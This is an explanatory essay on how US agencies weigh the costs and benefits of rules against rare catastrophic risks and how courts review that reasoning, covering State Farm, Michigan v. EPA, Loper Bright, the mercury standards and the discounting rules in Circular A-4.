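# Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic tail risks under judicial review

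## How agencies weigh costs and benefits, and how courts check them

In the United States, federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write most of the detailed rules that businesses must follow. Before issuing an expensive rule, an agency normally prepares a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's gains and losses, in money where possible. People and companies that the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency reasoned badly enough. This system developed around frequent harms, like car crashes and dirty air, where last year's deaths are a decent guide to next year's. It is less suited to tail risks, which are possible outcomes with a low probability and very large harm.

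Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $200 million a year. It guards against a disaster that has never happened and would do $1 trillion of damage. The agency's experts put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 each year and expect the rule to halve it. Removing a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion is worth $500 million a year, which is $300 million more than the rule costs. The industry's experts agree with all of this except the starting probability, which they put at 1 in 10,000. With that probability, the benefit is only $50 million a year, which is $150 million less than the cost.

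Waiting for evidence doesn't help much. The chance of getting through fifty years without the disaster is about 95% if the agency is right and about 99.5% if the industry is right. Both sides should expect no disaster in that time, so a judge would learn almost nothing from its absence about who has the better estimate.

### Expected value and the price of a life

The calculation in the example is an expected value: the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. For a rule that makes one disaster less likely, it comes down to

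yearly benefit = (probability without the rule − probability with it) × loss.

An agency can also use break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce the yearly probability of a disaster to justify its cost. Dividing the $200 million cost by the $1 trillion loss gives a minimum reduction of 1 in 5,000. The industry thinks the whole risk is only 1 in 10,000, so by its estimate no rule at this price could be worth having, even one that made the disaster impossible.

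To value deaths avoided, agencies use the value of a statistical life, a money value for small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one death avoided. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people, it avoids ten deaths a year on average, which the department would value at $142 million, or $142 per person.

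Both tools are less reliable for rare catastrophes. Expected value is a good summary when the same risk recurs thousands of times, as with car crashes, because the actual benefit is then close to the average. The rule in the example has a 1,999-in-2,000 chance of preventing nothing in any given year. Its entire justification is an unmeasured probability multiplied by a loss that no one has observed.

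The value of a statistical life is hard to scale up to catastrophes, because what someone would pay to avoid a tiny personal risk is a poor guide to what a country should pay to avoid losing a city. Multiplying $14.2 million by 340 million Americans gives about $4.8 quadrillion, or roughly 160 years of national output, which is hard to interpret as an amount anyone would be willing to pay. Even that sum can be too low. Livermore (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that adding up the value of everyone alive leaves out the future lives that human extinction would prevent. Livermore also worries about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an agency reduces a future cost or benefit to state its value today. At 3% a year, $1 trillion of damage a century from now counts as roughly $52 billion.

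### From statute to lawsuit

A rule starts with a statute in which Congress gives an agency power over some subject, sometimes with a deadline and pages of instructions, sometimes with little more than a phrase about safety. How the agency uses that power depends on politics, lawsuits, budgets and recent failures. Livermore thinks the way agencies choose what to regulate is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than any defect in the arithmetic. Agencies seldom analyze rules they haven't proposed, so cost-benefit analysis can stop a bad rule but does little to prompt a good one. Livermore thinks some measures against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, would already pass under existing methods.

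Once the agency decides to act, it drafts a proposed rule and a regulatory impact analysis, which contains its cost-benefit analysis. Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace this duty to an order President Reagan signed in 1981, which for the first time made all executive agencies analyze the costs and benefits of their major rules. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs. Clinton's order requires a reasoned determination that benefits *justify* costs, rather than that they outweigh them, and leaves more room for effects that nobody can price.

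The order's most demanding requirements apply to "economically significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) still defines these mainly as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, so the $200 million rule would qualify. Independent agencies like the Securities and Exchange Commission were outside this system until a 2025 order brought them in, according to the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the cost-benefit mandate, in an article that Speck (2026) excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

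The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major rules before publication. Its staff circulate the draft to other agencies and check the analysis against Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions on regulatory impact analysis. They can press for changes or send the rule back to the agency. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the rule, answers the significant objections, and returns the final version to OIRA for review. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Speeding Up Deregulation*, notes that an October 2025 memorandum set shorter review times for deregulatory actions. These shorter times do not apply to new safety rules.

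Opponents of a rule may then sue. Some statutes send them straight to a federal court of appeals, and others have them start in a district court. Either way, the judges normally rely on the record the agency had when it decided, including the regulatory impact analysis. If the agency loses, the court can vacate the rule, which cancels it, or send it back to the agency for a better explanation.

### What the judges look for

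Challenges to an agency's reasoning mostly rest on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration's auto safety regulators had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, on the ground that carmakers would install belts that drivers could simply detach. The Supreme Court ruled against them, in part because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it:

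- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it
- reached a result so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

None of these is a test of whether the agency got the right answer. In the example, a court applying *State Farm* would ask whether the agency addressed the lower estimate of the yearly probability, 1 in 10,000, and had a reason for preferring its own, 1 in 1,000. The court wouldn't try to determine which estimate is correct. An agency that hid the disagreement would be much more likely to lose than one that discussed it openly and reached a debatable conclusion.

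The same logic is a reason not to treat a benefit as zero because it is uncertain. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2026) applies this argument to the Trump administration's move to drop estimates of environmental benefits. Compliance costs are uncertain too, and agencies often get them wrong, so dropping only the benefit estimates looks arbitrary. This is a commentator's argument, not a holding, but it seems right under *State Farm*, since an important benefit is surely an important aspect of the problem.

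The amount of explanation courts require varies a good deal. In June 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out part of an EPA rule on fuel economy testing as "unreasonable and unreasonably explained", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's 2024 Fuel Economy Testing Standards Vacated on Appeal* (2025). A year earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court faulted a plan for cutting smog-forming pollution in 23 states. Other court orders had suspended the plan in twelve of them, and the majority found that the EPA had not explained why its measures would still be cost-effective in the rest. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, objects that the agency had given an explanation along those lines and that the Court dismissed it. Revesz ran OIRA for the last two years of the Biden administration and so isn't a neutral observer, but Justice Barrett made a similar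 point in her dissent.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling did not remove deference on facts and policy, which the Administrative Procedure Act still requires. So if the $200 million rule is based on a statute about "unreasonable risk", the court will decide independently whether a disaster that has never happened can count as such a risk. It should still defer to a well-explained estimate that the probability is 1 in 1,000.

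Legal and policy questions are not always easy to separate. Deciding how large a small chance must be before it is "unreasonable" is partly a matter of what the word means and partly a matter of how much risk to tolerate. Revesz cites the legal scholar Christopher Walker's complaint that *Loper Bright* gives no indication of how broadly to define the category of policy questions. The change may also matter less than the reaction to it suggested. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) compares agencies' results in court across several historical deference regimes and leaves open the possibility that the doctrine makes no difference to who wins.

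### Why a flawed analysis can still sink a rule

Nobody can win a lawsuit just by showing that an agency violated Executive Order 12866. The order is an instruction from the president to subordinates, and section 10 rules out any new grounds for judicial review. Circular A-4 gives guidance on carrying out the order and has no greater force. If an agency ignores either of them, it is up to OIRA and the president to correct it.

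Courts can review an agency's cost-benefit analysis even when the statute did not require one. In 2008 the EPA required renovators of older housing to contain lead dust, but let homeowners opt out if no young children or pregnant women lived there. In 2010 it removed the opt-out. Builders sued, arguing among other things that the costs of the change exceeded its benefits. The case, *National Association of Home Builders v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules. Judge Merrick Garland wrote for the court that the statute told the EPA to consider economic consequences but did not require it to show that benefits outweighed costs. The EPA had done a cost-benefit analysis anyway, and Garland wrote that when an agency chooses to rely on one, "a serious flaw undermining that analysis can render the rule unreasonable."

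The EPA still won the case. Courts review such analyses deferentially, and Garland described the challengers' burden of showing error as high. The builders forfeited their best argument by not raising it during the comment period or in their opening brief. They claimed that the agency had compared the *additional* costs of the new rule with its *total* benefits, which would have been a serious mistake, but Garland thought that this misread the EPA's method in any case. An industry that wants a court to consider its 1-in-10,000 estimate of a tail risk should therefore submit that estimate to the agency during the comment period.

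The opinion also matters when a new administration takes a different view of the danger. Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, Garland held that an agency may change its policy without new evidence if it admits the change and gives good reasons. It must give a more detailed justification when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones, for example when an agency that once defended a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 switches to 1 in 10,000.

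Courts can also review a cost-benefit analysis when a statute requires the agency to weigh costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court read such a requirement into the word "appropriate". Cecot and Viscusi, who examined 38 appellate decisions, found courts also using an analysis as evidence when the agency had not relied on it. They cite a 2012 ruling against graphic cigarette warnings, in which the D.C. Circuit used the Food and Drug Administration's own analysis as evidence against the agency. They conclude that judges have often pushed agencies towards better and more transparent analyses, but are not consistently strict.

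Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, argue that courts should review agencies' cost-benefit analyses more strictly. The usual case for deference is that agency officials are experts and judges are not. Masur and Posner reply that officials can also be biased, and that numbers allow a generalist to check an expert, as a chief executive checks a division head's financial projections. This is persuasive for rules with decent data behind them. I'm less sure that it applies to tail risks, because a judge can check the multiplication and still have no way to check the probability. Masur and Posner acknowledge that quantification is sometimes impossible or pointless.

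### How often rules fail

Most major rules are never challenged in court. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, tracked all 1,870 major rules from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration and found challenges to 397 of them, or about 21%. Courts issued at least one opinion on 320 of the challenged rules and left 49% of those intact, so roughly one in eleven of all major rules did not survive litigation intact.

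The average success rate probably overstates an expensive safety rule's chances in court. Challengers sued over 76% of the EPA's major rules, compared with 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services, and only 36% of the EPA's challenged rules survived whole. The EPA's survival figure rises to 62% if mixed results are counted, including cases where the court sent a rule back but left it in force. Success rates have also fallen over time, from 63% for Clinton's rules to 31% for those of Trump's first term. Dimenstein and colleagues saw a partial recovery in their early look at the Biden years.

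There is less evidence on how often courts strike down rules because of flawed cost-benefit analysis. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024) followed 126 economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013, leaving out spending and revenue rules. Courts invalidated at least part of 23, about 18%. That count covers losses on every ground, so flawed analysis was the reason for at most 18% of the rules being struck down, and presumably far fewer. They also report an earlier review of major appellate cases in which someone challenged the analysis. Courts rejected 57% of those challenges, but the cases were selected, so the remaining 43% isn't a failure rate for analyses in general. Where courts struck something down, 56% of the decisions suggested that the agency had regulated too little.

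Carrigan and colleagues also compared these outcomes with the quality of the 126 analyses, using the 0-to-20 scores that trained evaluators had given them for an existing dataset, the Regulatory Report Card. Better analyses were associated with fewer losses in court, but only for the 53 rules where the agency had explained how it used the analysis. Among those, each extra point was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance of losing. When an analysis was very poor, scoring five or below, agencies seemed to fare worse if they explained how they used it than if they didn't. With only 23 losses and about twenty control variables, I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact numbers. The pattern does fit *Home Builders*, though, because an agency that justifies a rule by its analysis gives the court a reason to examine that analysis.

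## Michigan v. EPA: the duty to consider cost

When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990, it listed more than 180 hazardous air pollutants and ordered the EPA to limit them. It treated power plants separately because other parts of the Act, such as the new acid rain program, might reduce their emissions. The EPA had to study the health hazards that would remain, and then regulate the plants' hazardous emissions only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not make that finding without considering cost.

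The EPA first made the finding in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2012, when it issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards for coal- and oil-fired plants. It considered regulation appropriate because the emissions threatened health and the environment and because controls existed, and necessary because the Act's other requirements had not removed the threat. It deliberately left cost out of the finding and considered it only when setting the emission limits. Several states sued, along with industry and labor groups. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them 2–1, but the Supreme Court reversed 5–4.

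By 2012 the EPA had cost figures, because Executive Order 12866 had required a regulatory impact analysis. The agency expected the standards to cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of cutting the hazardous pollutants themselves at $4 million to $6 million a year. That figure counted only the IQ points that children would keep if the freshwater fish their families caught contained less mercury. The EPA described other benefits of cutting mercury and toxic metals but could not put a dollar value on them.

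Nearly all the benefits that the EPA valued in dollars came from reducing other pollutants. Equipment that removes toxic metals and acid gases also removes fine particles and sulfur dioxide, which contribute to fatal heart and lung disease. Including these co-benefits, the EPA estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year. Reductions in the hazardous pollutants accounted for about 0.01 percent of that total.

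### Scalia's majority and Kagan's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "appropriate and necessary" requires "at least some attention to cost". He read "appropriate" as a broad word that covers every relevant factor, and he thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of health benefits. The EPA had argued that cost was irrelevant because Congress mentioned it expressly elsewhere in the Act but not here. But Congress had also ordered a companion study of mercury covering both environmental effects and the cost of controls. The EPA had cited that study as a reason to consider environmental harm, while ignoring that the study also covered cost. Scalia called this selective reading an "interpretive gerrymander".

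Scalia also defined cost broadly, to include any disadvantage of a rule and not just the expense of complying. The government's lawyer had conceded that the EPA would still find regulation appropriate if the control technology did more damage to human health than the emissions did. Scalia replied, in the opinion's most quoted sentence, "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good."

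The majority did not hold that the EPA had to conduct a full cost-benefit analysis, with a monetary value assigned to every advantage and disadvantage. Scalia wrote that the agency could decide how to account for cost, within the limits of reasonable interpretation.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that cost is almost always relevant and that a rule would be unreasonable if the agency had given cost no thought. All nine justices therefore supported a presumption that agencies must consider cost unless Congress provides otherwise. A district judge extended that duty to financial regulators a year later, in a case about the insurer MetLife.

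The justices disagreed about when the EPA had to consider cost. Kagan pointed out that the EPA had considered it repeatedly after the initial finding, including when it sorted plants into categories and when it decided whether to go beyond the legal minimum for each category. That minimum was based on what the best-performing 12% of plants already achieved, so some companies had already managed to pay for it. She also doubted that anyone could estimate the cost of limits that did not exist yet. Scalia compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price because he plans to think about cost later, when choosing the sound system. Kagan compared it instead to a car owner who decides to replace worn-out brake pads before checking prices, knowing from experience that she can find an affordable set.

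The EPA lost even though its impact analysis estimated benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, because courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. The EPA had declared the analysis irrelevant to its finding, and the government conceded that the analysis had played no part in it.

In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a comment from the week of the ruling, the law professor Robert Glicksman objected that this puts agencies in a difficult position. They lose under *Michigan* if they ignore cost at the threshold, but they may lose under *State Farm* for going beyond the evidence if they guess at the cost of a rule they have not yet written. The problem is real but probably manageable, since Scalia required only some attention to cost and left the method open. An agency can also avoid it by making the threshold finding and proposing the limits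 together, as the EPA in effect did when it reaffirmed its finding in 2012.

### Statutes that forbid, limit or permit cost-weighing

The presumption in *Michigan* doesn't apply when Congress has written something more specific. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court considered a section of the Clean Air Act that tells the EPA to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Scalia, who also wrote the Court's opinion in *Michigan*, held that the EPA may not consider cost when setting those standards. The section doesn't mention cost, but it does specify the basis for the standards, and Scalia didn't believe Congress had granted so important a power through words like "adequate" and "requisite". States can still consider cost when they choose how to meet the standards.

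In *Michigan*, Scalia reduced *Whitman* to the "modest principle" that where Congress directs the EPA to regulate on the basis of a factor that does not include cost, courts should not normally read the statute as allowing the agency to consider cost anyway. Glicksman noted that this leaves unclear which other statutory phrases fall under *Whitman* and which under *Michigan*. A statute about "unreasonable risk" looks closer to *Michigan*, because it is hard to say whether a risk is reasonable without knowing what it would take to remove it. A statute that required "an adequate margin of safety against catastrophe" would look closer to *Whitman*.

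In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the industry argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to show that the benefits of its restrictions on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease in textile workers, justified the costs. The agency's statute required the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". Justice William Brennan held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. Under such a statute, cost matters only if it threatens the industry's ability to comply and survive.

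In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Court allowed an agency to weigh costs against benefits but did not require it to. Power plants kill fish when they draw in river water for cooling, and the Clean Water Act requires them to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The EPA had declined to require closed-cycle cooling, which recirculates the water, because fitting it to every existing large plant would cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the measures it chose. Scalia's majority held that "best" could reasonably mean most efficient, and that "minimizing" did not have to mean reducing the harm as far as possible at any price.

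Justice John Paul Stevens dissented in *Entergy*, partly because the EPA had put a dollar value only on fish that people catch. He said these were 1.8% of the fish affected, so the rest had in effect counted for almost nothing. The same problem arises with tail risks. An agency that is free to compare costs and benefits is also free to include only the benefits it can price, and the chance of an unprecedented disaster is among the hardest to price.

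These differences in statutory wording would determine what the parties argued about in the example of the $200 million safety rule. Under wording like that in *Whitman*, the industry could not object to the cost at all. Under "feasible", it would have to show that it could not bear the $200 million, and the size of the benefit would not matter. The choice between a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000 would determine whether the rule is worth its cost only if the statute required or allowed the agency to weigh benefits against costs. Congress would face the same choice of wording if it passed a statute on frontier AI.

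### What survives *Loper Bright*

The Court decided *Michigan* under the *Chevron* doctrine, which it abandoned in 2024, but the duty to consider cost doesn't depend on *Chevron*. Scalia asked only whether the EPA's reading was reasonable, and concluded that it was not. A reading that fails such a lenient test would also fail when judges decide for themselves which reading is best. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so *Entergy* still governs cooling water. But an agency interpreting a different ambiguous statute can no longer expect a court to accept its view of the role of cost merely because that view is reasonable.

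Roberts also cited *Michigan* to explain what discretion agencies keep. He noted that Congress sometimes uses a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". When a statute contains such a word, judges decide how far the agency's discretion extends and then check that it reasoned properly within those limits. For a rule about a tail risk, a court would decide for itself that "appropriate" requires the agency to consider cost. The agency could then choose an expected-value calculation, a break-even analysis or a written comparison to account for cost, and the court should defer to a well-explained choice.

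As with "unreasonable risk", an industry could try to recast this choice of method as a question of statutory meaning. It could argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance is not the kind of "good" that "appropriate" refers to, and ask the judges to decide the point without deferring to the agency.

### The mercury finding from 2016 to 2026

The ruling had little immediate effect on power plants. They had been required to comply since April 2015, two months before the decision, and Glicksman cited a report that as many as 70% of the affected sources might already be in compliance. The D.C. Circuit then sent the rule back to the agency without vacating it, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *On Remand, EPA Determines Cost of Mercury Air Rule was Reasonable*. An EPA fact sheet (2016) confirmed that the plants' obligations had not changed.

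The EPA responded to the Court with its *Supplemental Finding That It Is Appropriate and Necessary* (2016). Its preferred approach compared the standards' $9.6 billion cost with the industry's finances. The cost came to about 3% of annual electricity sales, which the EPA considered reasonable given the hazards. The EPA also offered a full cost-benefit analysis that included co-benefits as an alternative justification.

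The first approach is relevant to tail risks because it requires no probability estimate. An agency could describe a potential disaster, show that an industry can easily afford the precautions, and conclude that they are appropriate. Opponents would reply that a measure can be affordable and still useless. No court has decided whether this approach satisfies *Michigan*. Coal interests challenged the finding, and the EPA (2017) defended it in a brief filed two days before President Trump first took office. The D.C. Circuit put the case on hold that April and never ruled on the merits.

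The Trump administration then reversed the finding. The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020) primarily compared the cost of compliance with the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants, and concluded that regulation was not appropriate and necessary. An EPA fact sheet (2020) explained that the mercury standards would still stay in place because the agency was not removing power plants from its list of regulated sources.

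Under President Biden, the EPA's *Final Revocation of the 2020 Reconsideration* reversed the agency's position again in 2023, reaffirming that regulation was appropriate and necessary after considering cost. By then the EPA had updated some of its information and believed its original cost estimate had been billions of dollars too high. But most of the disagreement among the 2016, 2020 and 2023 decisions was about which benefits to count and how to treat those without a price.

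In 2024 the EPA tightened the standards. It cut the limit on filterable particulate matter, a stand-in for toxic metals other than mercury, by two-thirds. It also required continuous monitoring and set a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. The second Trump administration repealed all three changes in February 2026, in the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). The 2012 standards remain in force, and a fact sheet from the EPA (2026) credits them with sharply reducing mercury emissions from coal plants, which in 2021 were 90% below their level before the standards.

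In the official text of the repeal, attached to Earthjustice's *Petition for Review*, the EPA states that it is not reconsidering its 2023 finding that regulation is appropriate and necessary. But it relies on *Michigan* to interpret a separate provision, which requires the agency to review its hazardous-pollutant standards every eight years and revise them "as necessary", taking account of new technology. The EPA now reads "necessary" to include a comparison of costs with expected benefits, and concludes that the 2024 changes were too expensive. On March 30, 2026, twenty health and environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to review the repeal.

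Part of the EPA's new reasoning would matter a great deal for tail risks. The agency now gives cost additional weight when the remaining cancer risk is below 1 in 1 million (Hart-Curran 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). The EPA had estimated the highest cancer risk from a coal plant's non-mercury metals at 0.3 in 1 million, so it decided further controls were unnecessary unless they were cheap.

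A threshold of this kind measures the risk to each person but not how many people would be harmed together. Suppose every American had a 1-in-2-million chance of dying in some way. If the risks were independent, about 170 people would die. If the risk came from a single disaster that would kill everyone, there would almost certainly be no deaths, but there would be a 1-in-2-million chance of 340 million. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but few people would regard the two as equivalent. The EPA designed its test for routine emissions, and an agency that used it for catastrophes would need to explain why it was suitable.

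### Whether co-benefits count

The majority in *Michigan* declined to decide whether the EPA could have counted the benefits of cutting fine particles and sulfur dioxide. At oral argument, Chief Justice Roberts worried that the agency might be using one program to get around the limits of another. Congress had created a separate system for fine particles, with its own procedures and a large role for the states. If nearly all the benefits of a mercury rule come from cutting particles, a skeptical judge may suspect that mercury is a pretext for regulating them.

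The case for counting co-benefits draws on Scalia's reasoning. If cost includes any disadvantage of a rule, it includes harmful side effects, such as pollution from the control equipment. It would be strange to count those and ignore beneficial side effects. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this view in *U.S. Sugar v. EPA* (2016), when it let the agency consider co-benefits in choosing how to regulate hydrogen chloride from industrial boilers.

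Economically, the argument for counting co-benefits is clearly stronger, because people breathe the cleaner air whichever program produced it. Roberts's concern is better understood as one about legal authority. Even if a benefit is real, Congress may not have authorized the agency to pursue it under a particular statute.

The EPA's accounting can change substantially from one rule to the next, as its 2024 and 2026 mercury rules show. Hart-Curran compares the two regulatory impact analyses, which both cover 2028 to 2037. In 2024 the EPA estimated $790 million in compliance costs, $260 million in health benefits from reduced particles and ozone, and $130 million in climate benefits. In 2026 it estimated that repealing the 2024 rule would save $670 million in compliance costs, but it cited uncertainty and put no dollar value on any health or climate damage. Neither administration put a dollar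 value on the effects of mercury and the other hazardous pollutants, although the 2026 analysis projected that the repeal would raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030.

The priced benefits of the 2024 rule were $390 million, about half its cost, so the EPA had to rely on unquantified benefits to justify it. The 2026 analysis has the opposite weakness, since any repeal will look worthwhile if the agency counts only the savings. Hart-Curran expects challengers to argue that the EPA failed to explain why it abandoned its earlier treatment of health effects. That argument seems promising under *Home Builders*.

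Co-benefits could also help justify a rule against a tail risk. Suppose the precautions in the $200 million rule would also prevent $210 million a year in ordinary accidents, for which there is good data. The rule's benefits would then exceed its cost even if the disaster were impossible, and the agency could avoid most of the dispute about probability. But if Congress had authorized the agency to prevent only catastrophes, the industry would argue that the accidents were the real reason for the rule and lay outside the agency's power. The agency would do best to present the two benefits separately and say whether it would adopt the rule for either one alone.

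### What "more harm than good" means for a disaster that may never happen

Scalia did not have to say whether "harm" and "good" refer to what a rule will probably do, what it does on average, or what it might do. The distinction made little difference for the mercury standards. Kagan cited estimates of up to 11,000 premature deaths avoided each year, and when harms are that common, the likely result is close to the average. For the $200 million rule, the likely result is very different from the average. The rule would cost $10 billion over fifty years, before discounting, and even by the agency's figures it has about a 97.5% chance of never preventing a disaster.

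An industry would say that such a rule does more harm than good, because that will almost certainly be its actual effect. Ordinary usage gives this reading some support, since "does" refers to actual effects. The statute in *Michigan* also gives it some support, because Congress asked the EPA to study hazards "reasonably anticipated to occur", and most people would not anticipate a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. A further, practical worry is that an agency can make almost any rule look worthwhile by multiplying a large enough loss by a probability that nobody can check.

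The agency would answer that a precaution does good by reducing risk, whether or not the disaster would have happened. On that reading, the rule does $500 million of good a year at a cost of $200 million. People don't consider their fire insurance premiums wasted when their house doesn't burn down, and Kagan's car owner replaces her brake pads even though most trips don't involve an emergency.

The agency could also cite *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), about lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to prove that harm was probable. The court reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so it can arise from "a lesser risk of a greater harm". The court was interpreting a different phrase, long before *Michigan*, but if an agency can weigh probability and severity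 together when it identifies a danger, it should arguably be able to do the same when it decides whether a response is appropriate.

The expected-value reading is better. Scalia understood "appropriate" to include all the relevant factors, and a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing $1 trillion in damage is surely relevant. Most flood defenses and many building codes would also fail if judged by their most likely result, and it would be strange to assume Congress intended that test without clear language. The worry about unverifiable probabilities is serious, but it concerns the quality of the agency's evidence, which courts can examine under *State Farm* without changing the meaning of "harm".

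A third reading, that the mere possibility of a huge harm is enough to justify a rule's cost, would give the agency too much power. Any rule that cost less than $1 trillion would pass, however remote the danger, so cost would no longer limit the agency. Opponents could make the same argument against a rule by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

Even on the expected-value reading, *Michigan* doesn't set a threshold for how far costs may exceed benefits. With the industry's starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the rule produces $50 million in benefits a year at a cost of $200 million, a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio in *Michigan* was at least 1,600 to 1, without co-benefits. Scalia did not say how large a gap must be to count as "significant", or what a court should do when the ratio depends almost entirely on whose experts the court believes.

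## Circular A-4: the 2003 rules, the 2023 revision and the 2025 reversal

*Michigan* requires agencies to consider cost but lets them choose the method. Most follow Circular A-4, which is written by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Bush administration issued it in 2003, the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, and the second Trump administration restored the 2003 text in February 2025. An agency could reach opposite conclusions about the same precaution under the two versions, especially if the disaster it is meant to prevent is decades away or would ruin the people it hits.

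Neither version has a section on catastrophic risk, so an agency has to work from general provisions on discounting, uncertainty and delay. The main differences are:

| | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with results at both | 2% for the first 30 years, then a declining schedule |
| Later generations | Optional extra test at a lower rate | Declining schedule by default |
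| Attitude to risk | Assume risk neutrality, or explain why not | Account for risk aversion where it matters |
| Very uncertain effects | Scenarios without probabilities, if the science allows no more | The same, but uncertainty alone is no reason to omit an effect |
| Formal probability analysis | Rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more | Same threshold, "when feasible and appropriate" |
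| Worst-case analysis | "Not usually adequate" | "Of limited use" |
| Delay | An option whose value counts against acting now | An option, but possibly a costly one if the harm is irreversible |

### Discounting a distant disaster

The 2003 version has two discount rates because a rule's costs can reduce either consumption or investment. The 3% rate approximates the rate at which people discount future consumption, and OMB based it on the long-run return on government debt. The 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment. OMB adopted it in 1992, lowering its default from 10%.

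An agency converts a future loss into today's money with the formula

present value = loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

For a loss of $1 trillion, the results are:

| | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in 10 years | $508 billion | $744 billion | $820 billion |
| Loss in 50 years | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |

Suppose an industry could spend $150 million today to remove a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $1 trillion on a known future date. If the date is ten years away, the precaution is worth more than it costs at all three discount rates, from $254 million at 7% to $410 million at 2%. If the date is fifty years away, it is worth $17 million at 7%, $114 million at 3% and $186 million at the 2023 rate of 2%, so only the last figure exceeds the cost.

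Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the present value of a benefit fifty years away by eleven, about as much as the tenfold disagreement over probability between the agency and the industry in the $200 million example. For a benefit ten years away, it multiplies the value by only 1.6, so parties disputing a near-term disaster should focus on the probability. The discount rate doesn't matter in the $200 million example, because the industry pays that amount every year and the public gets that year's reduction in risk. It matters when people pay now and the benefit comes much later, which is why estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, depend so heavily on it.

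The 2003 version lets an agency test effects on later generations at a lower rate, in addition to reporting results at 3% and 7%. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2007) argued in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that even this goes too far, because preferential rates for later generations produce inconsistencies, and that agencies should discount all effects in the same way. At 3%, an effect a thousand years away gets a weight of 1.45 × 10⁻¹³, which makes a $1 trillion loss worth about 15 cents today. This did not alarm Viscusi, but it would alarm anyone who thinks a disaster's date has no bearing on how bad it is for the people in it.

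Economics alone can't settle the disagreement over discounting, because the right approach depends on ethical judgments such as how much to value people in future generations (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2023). OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) acknowledged the view that governments should treat all generations equally. It also supported lower long-term rates for a reason that doesn't depend on ethics, since nobody knows what the right rate will be in a century.

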